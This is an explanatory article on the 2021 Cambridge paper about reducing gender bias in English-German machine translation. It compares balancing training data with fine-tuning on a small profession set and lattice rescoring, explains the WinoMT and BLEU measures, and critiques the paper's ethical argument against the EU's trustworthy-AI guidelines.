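# The practical ethics of reducing gender bias in machine translation: the 2021 paper by Marcus Tomalin and colleagues

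## The advice to remove bias before training, and how translation bias was measured by 2020

In March 2021, Tomalin, Byrne and three colleagues at the University of Cambridge argued in *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation* that correcting a translation system after training works better than removing bias from its data beforehand. Official advice about artificial intelligence commonly recommended removing the bias first. The researchers trained a system on biased data, then corrected it with 388 short, gender-balanced sentences. It got people's gender right more often, and translated better, than systems they had trained on data balanced in advance.

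### How a translation system learns gender

Neural machine translation uses a neural network that has learned to translate from examples, without being given a dictionary or a grammar. The examples form a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. During training, a program adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the translation in each pair more probable. The English-German corpus at Cambridge held 17.2 million pairs from sources including web pages and translations of the Bible.

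Anyone who wants to balance such data has to match every edit on one side of a sentence pair with an edit on the other. Tomalin and colleagues give a pair in which the English sentence is "Now, however, he is to go before the courts once more" and the German sentence uses the pronoun "er". If "he" is changed to "she" and the German is left alone, the network will learn from this pair that "she" translates as "er". The German edit is often larger than the English one. "A good doctor" is the same phrase for a man and a woman, but in German the article, adjective and noun all change, from "ein guter Arzt" for a man to "eine gute Ärztin" for a woman.

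The network also learns how often each form occurs. In a 5% sample of the corpus, the researchers counted the masculine "Arzt" 853 times and the feminine "Ärztin" 35 times, a ratio of about 24 to one. (Their text gives the ratio as 38, which does not match their counts.) Part of the gap is convention, since German writers often use the masculine for a doctor of either sex. But women made up 45.5% of doctors in Germany in 2014, and the corpus contains few examples of doctors identified as women.

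Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, illustrated the consequence with the sentence "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy." Although "she" could be the nurse, most readers take it to mean the doctor, so a human translator writes "die Ärztin". A biased system writes "der Arzt", which makes the doctor a man. Their own system did worse with a sentence about a cleaner who hates the developer "because she always leaves the room dirty". It made the developer masculine and then translated "she" as "er". Translation systems usually write from left to right, so an early mistake can cause later ones, and in this case a German reader cannot tell that the developer is a woman.

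Some sentences, such as "The doctor had been busy", don't indicate a person's gender, so there is no correct gender to use in translation. By convention, a German translation would use the masculine form for the doctor. Saunders and Byrne considered only sentences that make the gender clear. They also considered only masculine and feminine forms, because the languages they could test had no widely accepted non-binary ones.

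### The official advice

An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (the Guidelines). The group presented them on 8 April 2019, after a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The Guidelines are not binding. They set out seven requirements, including human oversight, accountability, and privacy and data governance, the last of which covers training data. The group warned that data may contain socially constructed biases as well as errors, and wrote: "This needs to be addressed prior to training with any given data set."

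A system that learns from skewed data reproduces the skew and sometimes magnifies it, so it seems sensible to correct the data first. In the same passage, the group also asked developers to test and document their data and processes at every step from planning to deployment. But it did call for bias to be corrected before training, and its phrase "any given data set" allows no exceptions.

The UK government gave similar advice two months later. Its Office for Artificial Intelligence and Government Digital Service led work on a guide for public bodies, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, contributed the guidance on ethics, according to the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019). Tomalin and colleagues cite the guide's advice to use only fair and equitable datasets. In the print version of January 2020, the UK Government's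 *A guide to using AI in the public sector*, that advice applies only if a system "processes social or demographic data". The guide also lists three other requirements, which concern the model's design, its outcomes and how an organisation puts it to use. The British advice is therefore narrower than the quotation suggests. It is doubtful whether millions of translated sentences count as demographic data, so the Guidelines are a clearer target for the criticism by Tomalin and colleagues.

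### WinoMT

To find out whether the advice works for translation, researchers need a way to count gender errors. Before 2019 they had mostly small qualitative studies. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built the first large test, WinoMT, by combining two older sets of English sentences, Winogender and WinoBias. Each of its 3,888 sentences mentions two people by their roles and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Here "she" refers to the developer, so a German translation needs the feminine "die Entwicklerin".

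The correct gender is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240. The sentences also differ in whether they fit gender stereotypes, which the compilers judged by US labour statistics. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) lists 1,584 sentences that fit the stereotype (a female nurse), 1,584 that go against it (a male nurse) and 720 that do neither.

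Scoring is automatic. The system under test translates every sentence. A program then aligns each translation with the English, word by word, to find which word stands for "the developer", and a second program analyses the form of that word to determine its gender. Because nobody has to write a model translation, Stanovsky and colleagues could cover eight languages at once. Four measures matter for the Cambridge work:

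- Gender accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the person the pronoun refers to gets the right gender.
- The masculine to feminine ratio, M:F, divides the number of people the system made masculine by the number it made feminine. It should be close to 1.
- ΔG is the F1 score on masculine cases minus the F1 score on feminine cases. F1 combines two proportions. For the feminine cases, recall (R) is the share of the women whom the system made feminine, and precision (P) is the share of the people it made feminine who really were women. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), usually multiplied by 100, and it is low if either proportion is low.
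- ΔS is the score on sentences that fit the stereotype minus the score on those that go against it. Stanovsky and colleagues calculated it from F1 and the Cambridge researchers from accuracy, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

None of these measures is safe to read alone. For example, a system that makes everybody masculine is right in 1,826 of 3,888 sentences, an accuracy of 47%. Men make up about half of the people in both the stereotypical sentences and the other group, so the system scores about 50% on both and its ΔS is close to zero. Anyone who looked only at ΔS would conclude that the system does not stereotype. The bias is visible in ΔG, because F1 is 64 for men, with perfect recall and 47% precision, but zero for women.

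An accuracy of 47% is just as uninformative, because a system would get the same score by tossing a coin for each person or by following the stereotype every time. The first three rows of this table follow from the make-up of the test, and Stanovsky and colleagues measured the last two in 2019.

| System | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes everyone masculine | 47 | 64 | about 0 |
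| Tosses a coin | 47 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 47 | about 0 | 100 |
| SYSTRAN, English to Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft Translator, English to German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

SYSTRAN's Arabic came close to the imaginary all-masculine system, with the smallest ΔS and the largest ΔG of all the commercial results in the study. Microsoft's German had the highest accuracy of any and translated men and women equally well on average, but it did far better when a person matched the stereotype. Saunders and Byrne warned that a system can have a small ΔS because it makes most people masculine, so they made accuracy their main objective and used M:F to check how meaningful ΔS was.

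Translation systems handled gender poorly in 2019. Google Translate's accuracy ranged from 37.7% into Russian to 63.6% into French, and every system did better on stereotypical sentences than on the others. When Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before every woman's occupation and "handsome" before every man's, Google's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. The pronoun already settled the person's gender without the adjectives, so Google's system was evidently relying on associations between words instead of identifying whom the pronoun referred to.

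Native speakers who checked samples of WinoMT's results agreed with 87% of them on average, and with each other 90% of the time. The test is therefore accurate enough to show large differences between systems, but less reliable for differences of a point or two. Its sentences are artificial, and its makers warned that a developer could easily overfit to them, tuning a system to do well on the test without fixing the wider fault. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) also pointed out, in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, that WinoMT checks the gender of only one of the two people in each sentence. A system can therefore score well by giving both people the pronoun's gender, without working out which of them the pronoun refers to.

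Researchers adopted WinoMT anyway, since little else allowed comparison across languages. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) extended it to Czech and Polish to test the entries in that year's main machine translation competition. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (2020) contrasts its own synthetic sentences with MuST-SHE, another 2020 benchmark, which draws on naturally occurring language.

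### BLEU

A system could get every gender right and still translate badly, so the Cambridge researchers also measured general quality. They used BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), the standard measure at the time, which compares a system's output with a human translation of the same text. BLEU calculates what share of the output's single words also occur in the human version, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the output is too short, on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 100 would mean a word-for-word match, which even a second human translator rarely achieves.

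WinoMT has no human translations, so BLEU has to be measured on other texts. For English to German, Tomalin and colleagues used about 3,000 sentence pairs from a standard news test. Gender accuracy and BLEU can therefore change quite independently. Writing "der Arzt" instead of "die Ärztin" changes two words in one sentence, and many news sentences contain no such choice, so gender errors hardly affect BLEU. The Cambridge claim concerns both how much gender accuracy a method gains and how much BLEU it loses.

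### The authors and their project

The paper was a collaboration between engineers and humanities scholars. According to its author statement, Marcus Tomalin wrote the first draft, Danielle Saunders built the translation systems, Stefanie Ullmann analysed the corpus and Shauna Concannon prepared the references. All five authors, including Bill Byrne, a professor of electrical engineering, contributed to the conception and design.

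Four of them worked on Giving Voice to Digital Democracies, a Cambridge project that began in October 2018. The Humanities and Social Change International Foundation funded both the project and the paper. CRASSH, the university's humanities research centre, describes the project on its page *Giving Voice to Digital Democracies* as a "Humanities-led project" on virtual assistants and other systems that use language. One of the project's central questions was how far developers can remove social biases from them. It held its first workshop, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), two weeks before the Guidelines appeared.

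Saunders was the exception, a doctoral student under Byrne with funding from a British research council. In the acknowledgements of the thesis *Domain adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, Saunders (2021) credited Tomalin, Ullmann and Concannon with pointing out the research on translation bias, a subject that then took up much of the doctorate's last year. The thesis was otherwise about domain adaptation, which means training a finished translation system further so that it can handle a particular kind of text, such as medical abstracts. Saunders and Byrne applied that technique to gender and published the engineering results in 2020, a year before the paper with Tomalin considered them in relation to the Guidelines.

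## The Cambridge experiments of 2020 and 2021: correcting the model or correcting the data

In April 2020 Saunders and Byrne proposed treating text without gender bias as a specialised kind of text and fine-tuning a trained translation system on it. Fine-tuning means continuing a system's training on a small new dataset. If this works, a few unbiased examples might help more than trying to remove bias from the whole training corpus. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to reduce gender bias in neural translation this way.

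### The profession set

Saunders and Byrne wrote the examples from a single template, "The [profession] finished [his/her] work." The professions came from a list that other researchers had drawn from US labour statistics. Saunders and Byrne removed the adjectives for particular fields, so that "industrial engineer" and "locomotive engineer" both became "engineer", and kept 194 professions. Each one occurs once with "his" and once with "her", which makes 388 sentences. They translated the sentences with a translation system and checked the results by hand. In German, "the trainer" is "der Trainer" in the sentence with "his" and "die Trainerin" in the sentence with "her".

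The sentences are monotonous, and each mentions only one person, so they contain no example of the problem WinoMT poses. Fine-tuning on them took minutes on one graphics processor. Even so, gender accuracy in English-to-German translation rose from 60.1% to 78.3%, above the 74.1% of Microsoft Translator, the best commercial result of 2019. The original system used masculine forms for 3.4 people for every one it gave a feminine form, and fine-tuning reduced that ratio to 1.3.

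Some of the improvement may have come from memorisation, because 86 of the 194 professions also occur in WinoMT. To test this, the researchers replaced the sentences containing those professions with others such as "The tall woman finished her work." Accuracy still reached 71.2%, so 11.1 of the 18.2 points of improvement remained. The check removed overlapping English words but could leave overlap in their German translations. If WinoMT contained "doctor" but not "physician", for example, "physician" could stay in the set, although both can be "Arzt" or "Ärztin" in German. Tomalin and colleagues argued in 2021 that the rest of the improvement isn't necessarily a flaw, because some gendered job titles may be too rare in the original corpus and fine-tuning can supply them.

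### Catastrophic forgetting and Elastic Weight Consolidation

Fine-tuning lowered the BLEU score on ordinary news from 42.7 to 40.8, even though the researchers stopped as soon as the score on a separate validation set had dropped by 5%. When they continued until the system had almost fully learned the 388 sentences, accuracy rose to 85.3% but BLEU fell to 36.5.

This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The network uses the same parameters for many purposes. Training on sentences about finished work adjusts those parameters to translate such sentences as well as possible, without any check that the network still translates news articles correctly.

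Saunders and Byrne limited the damage with Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method that Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, had developed at DeepMind. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the network predicts its training examples badly. The method adds a penalty for moving parameters away from their old values:

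L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

- θ stands for all the parameters of the network during fine-tuning, and θⱼ is one of them.
- L(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new data, here the profession set.
- θⱼᴮ is the value that the parameter had at the end of the original training (B is for "biased").
- Fⱼ, the Fisher information, measures how much the network's performance on the original data depends on that parameter. The researchers estimated it from samples of those data.
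- λ is a single number that sets how much the old ability counts against the new one. Saunders and Byrne chose it by looking at BLEU on the validation set.
- Σⱼ adds up the penalties for all the parameters.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs for the parameters that matter more. One of their experiments showed why the stiffness has to vary. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and then the same digits with the pixels shuffled. With no penalty, it forgot the original digits. With equally stiff springs on every parameter, it remembered them much better but could not learn the shuffled ones properly. With the springs weighted by F, it learned both.

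The same trade-off was milder in the translation system. Elastic Weight Consolidation brought BLEU back up to 42.2, half a point below the original system, but lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 74.2%. An engineer also needs the original parameters and at least a sample of the original training data to calculate F, so the method suits people who own the system they want to correct.

### Lattice rescoring

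Saunders and Byrne's other remedy for forgetting, lattice rescoring, leaves the original system unchanged and corrects its output. After the original system translates a sentence, a program looks up each word of the translation and adds its other gendered forms, such as "die Ärztin" for "der Arzt". This produces a lattice, a compact representation of all the versions of the sentence that differ only in gender. A fine-tuned model then scores these versions, and the most probable one becomes the output. Because this model can change only gendered forms, its poor general translation hardly matters. Rescoring with the heavily fine-tuned model gave an accuracy of 81.7% and a BLEU score of 42.5, both higher than with Elastic Weight Consolidation. Tomalin and colleagues did not include this method in their 2021 comparison.

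Lattice rescoring needs only the text a system produces, so the researchers could try it on commercial systems without knowing anything about their data. Accuracy in German rose from 48.6% to 78.4% for SYSTRAN and from 59.4% to 80.0% for Google. Microsoft's rose less, from 74.1% to 82.0%, but its gap between stereotypical and other sentences (ΔS) shrank from 30.2 points to 4.0. The method depends on the lattice containing the correct translation. Saunders later checked this on the profession set and found the correct German translation in the lattice for 68.0% of sentences about men but only 39.7% of sentences about women.

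Fine-tuning on the profession set also raised accuracy in Spanish, from 49.6% to 68.6%, and in Hebrew, from 51.3% to 65.7%. BLEU fell by about one point in each language.

### Three ways to balance the data

Saunders and Byrne had criticised the Guidelines for assuming that the source of bias in a dataset is obvious and easy to adjust. But they had not trained any system from scratch on balanced data, so they could not say how well the Guidelines' advice would have worked. Tomalin and colleagues ran that test for English-to-German translation.

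Balancing the corpus by hand was impractical, since one person spending five seconds on each of its 34.5 million sentences, counting both languages, would need five and a half years without a break. So the researchers automated the job using a list of 104 English word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "husband" and "wife". A sentence counts as gendered if it contains at least one word from the list. By the count in the 2020 paper, about 12% of the English sentences are gendered, and masculine ones outnumber feminine ones by 2.4 to one. The researchers then tried three schemes.

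- **Downsampling** removes data. A program counts the masculine and feminine terms on the English side of each sentence pair, and keeps the pair only if the two counts are equal. A sentence about a husband and wife stays, and one about a husband alone goes. Sentences without gendered terms also stay, because both counts are zero. This cut the corpus from 17.2 million pairs to 15.5 million.
- **Upsampling** duplicates data. The program keeps every pair and calculates the overall skew, the number of masculine terms minus the number of feminine ones. It then goes through the unbalanced pairs again and adds a second copy of any that reduces the skew, until the skew is zero. The corpus grew to 18.1 million pairs.
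- **Counterfactual augmentation** invents data. The program takes a gendered English sentence such as "He is a doctor" and swaps the gender to get "She is a doctor". The original, biased translation system translates the new sentence into German, and the program adds the new pair to the corpus, which grew to 18.6 million pairs.

The researchers then trained a new system from scratch on each corpus, using the same network design each time. The table combines their results with those of 2020. All the figures are for English-to-German translation. A good system has high BLEU and accuracy, an M:F ratio near 1, and ΔG and ΔS near zero.

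| System | BLEU | Gender accuracy (%) | M:F | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system (baseline) | 42.7 | 60.1 | 3.4 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| *Trained from scratch on balanced data* | | | | | |
| Downsampled | 38.2 | 47.9 | 7.1 | 39.8 | 8.0 |
| Upsampled | 40.4 | 62.0 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Counterfactual | 41.1 | 59.1 | 3.4 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| *Baseline, fine-tuned* | | | | | |
| Profession set | 40.8 | 78.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 6.5 |
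| Profession set without professions in WinoMT | 40.6 | 71.2 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| Profession set, Elastic Weight Consolidation | 42.2 | 74.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| Profession set, trained to convergence | 36.5 | 85.3 | 0.9 | −3.2 | 6.3 |
| Automatic counterfactual data | 42.5 | 64.0 | 2.7 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| *Baseline output, corrected by lattice rescoring* | | | | | |
| With the converged model | 42.5 | 81.7 | 1.1 | −2.4 | 1.5 |

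Upsampling was the most accurate of the three balancing schemes, at 62.0%. In relative terms, it raised accuracy by 3.2% over the baseline and lowered BLEU by 5.4%. Fine-tuning on the profession set with Elastic Weight Consolidation raised accuracy by 23.5% and lowered BLEU by 1.2%. The share of people given the wrong gender fell from 39.9% to 25.8%, a cut of about a third. In the thesis, Saunders made a perhaps fairer comparison, between systems that had lost about the same amount of general quality. Fine-tuning on the profession set without Elastic Weight Consolidation lost slightly less BLEU than upsampling did and was 16 points more accurate.

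### Why balancing failed

The main reason Tomalin and colleagues give is that balanced English does not produce balanced German. "Engineers say" contains no gendered term, so all three schemes ignore it, but its usual translation is the masculine "Ingenieure sagen". The corpus is full of such phrases, and adjusting the sentences that are visibly gendered in English does little to offset them.

Downsampling made the results worse, probably because it removed many of the rare German sentences with feminine forms. The resulting system translated seven people as masculine for every one it translated as feminine, and its accuracy of 47.9% is barely above that of a system that makes everyone masculine. Its low ΔS is misleading because it reflects this tendency to choose masculine forms.

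Upsampling added more feminine forms to the training data, and accuracy rose slightly. But the added forms came in repeated copies of the same sentences, and the researchers think the system overfitted to these copies, which would explain the lower BLEU. The copies also kept the gender roles of the original text, and ΔS rose from 13.4 to 17.5.

Counterfactual augmentation reduced general translation quality the least, but its accuracy on WinoMT was a point below the baseline's, a difference too small to mean much. The method is circular because the system that translates "She is a doctor" for the new corpus also tends to translate doctors as men. Training on some of the new pairs will presumably reinforce the error they were meant to correct. The researchers observe that good automatic swapping seems to require a less biased system to begin with.

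The researchers acknowledge that these three schemes are fairly crude. They considered other ways to choose which sentences to duplicate, such as starting with the most skewed ones, but expected no benefit. Saunders adds in the thesis that retraining can take days, which made the alternatives slow to explore. The results are good evidence against the methods readily available in 2020, but weaker evidence about balanced data itself, because none of the three corpora was really balanced on the German side.

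### Timing or data?

The 2021 paper presents its results as a contrast between removing bias before training and removing it afterwards, but the two approaches also used different kinds of data. The first trained systems on automatically balanced data, while the second corrected trained systems using sentences that people had written and checked. The second approach's better results could come from the timing, the quality of the sentences or both.

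Saunders and Byrne had already run an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. In 2020 they also fine-tuned the baseline on automatic counterfactual data, made up of the gendered sentences in the corpus plus gender-swapped copies that the baseline had translated. Accuracy reached only 64.0%, at 42.5 BLEU. A system trained from scratch with automatic counterfactuals scored 59.1%, and one fine-tuned on the profession set scored 78.3%. Fine-tuning instead of training from scratch therefore went with a gain of 4.9 points, and switching to the profession set went with a further 14.3. The second gain was still 7.2 points when the profession set left out the professions that occur in WinoMT.

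On these figures, the handmade sentences explain more of the improvement than waiting until after training does. This is an interpretation of the two papers together, and neither divides up the gain this way. Saunders comes close in the thesis, concluding that neither retraining nor fine-tuning on the automatic data brought strong improvements in gender accuracy. The counterfactual sets also differed. For retraining, the swapped sentences were a small part of a corpus in which most sentences have no gendered terms, while the fine-tuning set consisted entirely of gendered sentences and their swapped copies. The sizes don't quite match either, since the corpus grew by 1.4 million pairs in 2021, but the 2020 paper reports 2.1 million gendered pairs.

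A Barcelona study that Tomalin and colleagues cite offers a cleaner test of timing. In *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020) collected 54,000 English-Spanish sentence pairs from Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women, and combined them with two million pairs from the European Parliament. A system trained on the combined data from the start reached 47.3% accuracy. A system trained first on the parliamentary text and then on the same combined data reached 49.8%, a gain of 2.5 points. Most of the gain came from sentences that fit the stereotype, where accuracy rose by ten points, compared with five and a half on sentences that go against it.

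Good data can also be generated automatically. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) used more careful automatic swapping and roughly matched the results of the handmade profession set in Spanish and Italian.

Timing may still affect two other things, general translation quality and whether a tiny dataset has any effect. Training from scratch with automatic counterfactuals lowered the BLEU score by 1.6 points, while fine-tuning on them lowered it by 0.2. The profession set would make up about one sentence pair in 44,000 if it were added to the full corpus. The Cambridge researchers don't report trying this, but so few examples probably wouldn't have changed much. Fine-tuning gives such a small set a chance to have an effect, which makes it practical to use data that people can write and check in a reasonable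 time.

The profession set also had the advantage of resembling the test more closely than the balanced corpora did, since both the set and the test combine job titles with gendered pronouns. The balancing schemes dealt with gendered words of every kind, from "king" to "grandmother", and WinoMT doesn't test most of these. Removing the shared professions rules out simple memorisation of English words, but the broader resemblance remains. It also cannot show whether the system has learned whom a pronoun refers to, and Saunders found that simple adaptation tends to apply one person's gender to everybody in the sentence.

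## The ethical argument of March 2021

The experiments show which method scored better. Tomalin and colleagues also drew a moral from them, about what developers ought to do and what officials ought to advise. They don't number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Text that reflects the society it comes from is arguably not biased, and balancing it would make it so.
2. Developers should still build translation systems that are less biased than society, because technology influences how people behave.
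3. Nobody can balance millions of sentence pairs by hand, and automatic balancing harms translation while barely improving gender accuracy.
4. Fine-tuning a finished system on a few hundred balanced sentences improves gender accuracy a great deal and costs little quality.
5. It is therefore a mistake to tell developers that they must always remove bias before training, and the people who say so wrongly assume that all AI systems are alike.

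The experiments support the claims about automatic balancing and fine-tuning, with the reservations already described. The rest of the argument needs other support.

### Is a skewed corpus biased?

If most engineers are men, a corpus that mentions mostly male engineers is accurate, and editing it to even up the numbers would make it less accurate. Tomalin and colleagues compare such editing to positive discrimination in recruitment. They suggest that anyone who objects to sexist language should presumably persuade its speakers to change.

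Their own counts fit this view badly. The table shows how often the German words for eight occupations occur in their 5% sample of the corpus.

| Occupation | Masculine word | Feminine word | Feminine share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 451 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Physicist | 131 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Architect | 669 | 19 | 2.8 |
| Doctor | 853 | 35 | 3.9 |
| Seller | 436 | 19 | 4.2 |
| Politician | 544 | 27 | 4.7 |
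| Teacher | 1,125 | 147 | 11.6 |
| Nurse | 7 | 64 | 90.1 |

If the sample had matched the real share of women among German doctors, 45.5%, about 404 of its 888 doctors would have been "Ärztin" instead of 35.

German writers often use the masculine for either sex, so these figures don't show how far the corpus under-represents women. But the claim still fails, because this convention implies that the corpus reflects how Germans write rather than who works in Germany, and Tomalin and colleagues themselves call the masculine default "a form of structural bias".

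The corpus also isn't a sample of any one society, since it includes web pages and Bible translations. "Wife" occurs twice as often as "husband", largely in archaic biblical language, and "girl" often appears with adjectives such as "naked" and "hot", presumably because of the web pages.

A translator rarely needs to know how many doctors are women. If a sentence calls a doctor "she", the doctor is a woman, however few women practise medicine. Population figures could at most justify a guess when the original leaves the gender open, as Finnish does with "hän", which means both "he" and "she". In February 2020, Google Translate turned the Finnish for "hän is a doctor" into "She is a doctor" and made a nurse male. Tomalin and colleagues thought this reversal of the stereotypes was a response to criticism. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues tried the same sentences in February 2025 for *A decade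 of gender bias in machine translation* (2025), and both Google Translate and its rival DeepL produced a male doctor and a female nurse.

Accuracy isn't a reason to choose one method over the other either. The profession set has as many women as men in every profession, which is not true of any society, so if balancing a corpus introduces a bias, fine-tuning on the profession set does too.

### Behaviour-guiding technology

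Tomalin and colleagues ask whether AI systems should copy society's biases or be less biased than society. They favour the second, and call their position a cautious form of technological utopianism, the belief that technology can improve society.

Tomalin and colleagues draw philosophical support from Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology. In *Materializing Morality* (2006), Verbeek argued that objects influence what people do, whether or not their designers intended it. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, and a plastic cup encourages people to throw it away. The term "behaviour-guiding technology" comes from his later chapter, *Designing the Morality of Things* (2017).

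The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis had proposed using this influence deliberately. For example, a designer could give people a showerhead that saves water instead of telling them to take shorter showers. Critics replied that this would reduce human freedom and let engineers settle questions that should be decided politically. Verbeek answered that laws limit freedom too, and that objects will influence people even if designers refuse to think about it. The second objection was harder to dismiss, because designs don't come about democratically as laws do. Verbeek proposed bringing users, pressure groups and companies into the design process.

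Tomalin and colleagues adopt Verbeek's answer but not the remedy. They want the influence of technology to be as "overt", positive and libertarian as possible, and concede that people would first have to agree on which influences qualify, but they don't suggest how. The omission matters little when a sentence says that the doctor is a woman, since only the feminine form is correct, but it matters more when the gender is left open and users may reasonably want different translations.

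They also compare their adapted system to a speed camera, which can't stop anyone from speeding but encourages people to drive more ethically. They recognise one difference, that influencing behaviour is not the main purpose of a translation system, but there are others. Drivers slow down for a camera because they may be fined, while users of a translation system face no penalty. A user who can't read German won't notice whether the doctor is "Arzt" or "Ärztin". The system chooses the word itself, which makes it more like an automatic speed limiter. FutureLearn's *A Discussion about Moralising Technology*, an online course text that draws on Verbeek's work, favours limiters over cameras because fast cars and wide roads encourage speeding and the camera then gives drivers the opposite message.

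Tomalin and colleagues ask whether less sexist translation software would make people less sexist. They offer no evidence that it would, and admit that critics could call it naive to assume so. The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues cites research on language in general, in which masculine job titles reinforced stereotypes and affected women's success in those jobs. That research makes an effect of translation software plausible, but doesn't measure one.

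The reviewers are also wary of technological optimism. They recount a workshop at which the historian Londa Schiebinger described the problem to Google and several language-processing experts, who listened for about 20 minutes and said, "We can fix that!" The reviewers read 133 papers from the decade that followed and found no consensus on what an unbiased system would be.

### The cost of a feminine translation

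There is a case for less biased systems even if they change nobody's attitudes, because people also lose time and money to wrong translations. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured these losses in *What the Harm?*. They asked 88 professional translators and high-school students to correct Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish or German. For each sample of 250 sentences, the participants produced one version in which the people were women and another in which they were men. Nobody corrected the same sentence for both genders.

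In German, the feminine versions took 2 hours and 12 minutes and the masculine ones took 30 minutes. Participants had to change 228 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine, but only 40 to make them masculine. Across all six experiments, the feminine versions took about twice as long and needed 3.2 times as much editing. (The paper's introduction says four times.)

Savoldi and colleagues estimated that a customer whose translator charges by the amount of editing would pay €202.63 for the feminine Italian versions and €177.30 for the masculine ones. If the translator charges by the word, the customer pays the same for both and the translator does the extra editing unpaid. The exact price difference could easily change, because the rate rises when the edit score passes 10 and the feminine versions averaged 10.9.

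These are good reasons to want less biased systems, but they support the Cambridge method less directly. The English originals of the German sentences did not specify the person's gender. In the one sample where the English did, as it does in WinoMT, the feminine versions took only 36% longer. Saunders and Byrne designed their method for sentences like these, so it addresses the smaller part of the extra time. When the English does not specify gender, a system has to get it from another source or offer both versions, as Google Translate and DeepL now do for simple sentences.

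It is also unclear how much editing a gain in gender accuracy would save. Savoldi and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.19) between the extra editing and the gap between masculine and feminine BLEU scores, and they didn't test WinoMT's measures.

### Could people balance the corpus by hand?

The researchers' estimate of five and a half years is based on working around the clock at five seconds a sentence. At 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take one person 24 years.

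But most of the sentences may not need editing, since Saunders and Byrne counted only 2.1 million pairs with a gendered English word. At five seconds a sentence, one person could work through both sides of those pairs in about three working years, and thirty people could do it in five weeks.

Five seconds is too short, though. In the post-editing study by Savoldi and colleagues, professionals averaged 32 to 43 seconds a sentence when making translations feminine. At 35 seconds for each of the 2.1 million pairs, the work would take ten people a year. A large company could afford that, but it would be expensive for a university.

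A better objection to manual balancing is that it would miss phrases such as "engineers say", which are gendered only in German. The editors would have to read the rest of the corpus to find them, which would again take decades of working time. Tomalin and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing would shorten the work but make its quality hard to control. They are right that manual balancing is impractical, though they underestimate the time needed for editing and overestimate the number of sentences with an obvious problem.

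### One rule for every AI system

Tomalin and colleagues blame the official advice partly on a cultural divide. They write that people who build AI systems generally use Python, while people who discuss them in boardrooms use PowerPoint. The second group tends to assume that all AI systems have similar properties, and so recommends the same treatment for all of them.

This criticism is fair because the Guidelines' demand applies to "any given data set". One counterexample refutes a rule without exceptions, and machine translation was a counterexample with the methods of 2020. Balancing had worked elsewhere, and Saunders and Byrne cite earlier research in which gender-swapped sentences improved a program that works out whom English pronouns refer to. Swapping is much easier when there is no translation that must be changed to match.

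The right method seems to depend on the system, but Tomalin and colleagues don't say how an official could tell in advance which datasets developers can safely balance. They sensibly call for more collaboration between programmers, designers and legislators, but they don't offer a better rule for the Guidelines.

### From better results to an ethical preference

If less biased translations are good for society, they are good however developers achieve them. The same ethical premises would have supported upsampling if it had raised gender accuracy to 78% without harming translation quality. The preference for fine-tuning therefore depends on the experimental results, and a better way of balancing data could change it.

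Choosing between the methods requires a value judgement as well as experimental results. Prolonged fine-tuning gave the highest gender accuracy, while Elastic Weight Consolidation was less accurate on gender but preserved more general translation quality. Tomalin and colleagues recommend Elastic Weight Consolidation as a better balance, but don't explain how much general quality it is worth losing for a fairer system.

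Saunders and Byrne argued in 2020 that fine-tuning preserves privacy because it needs no access to the original training data, which is an ethical reason to favour it apart from its scores. Ordinary fine-tuning and lattice rescoring don't need that access, but Elastic Weight Consolidation uses samples of the data. The 2021 paper doesn't repeat the argument.

They also wrote that fine-tuning avoids having to find every bias in the data beforehand. That is only partly an advantage, since whoever writes the new sentences still has to know which bias to correct, and the profession set, for example, does not correct bias about race or age.

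Tomalin and colleagues don't argue from data integrity or transparency. They use the word "integrity" only when quoting a passage from the Guidelines that goes on to warn about malicious data. They list transparency among the usual concerns of AI ethics but don't develop it, though their wish for "overt" influence comes close. They could have made a good argument from transparency, because Saunders and Byrne published the profession set, and anyone can read its English side in about half an hour at five seconds a sentence, which nobody could do with 17.2 million pairs.

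### Does fine-tuning only hide the bias?

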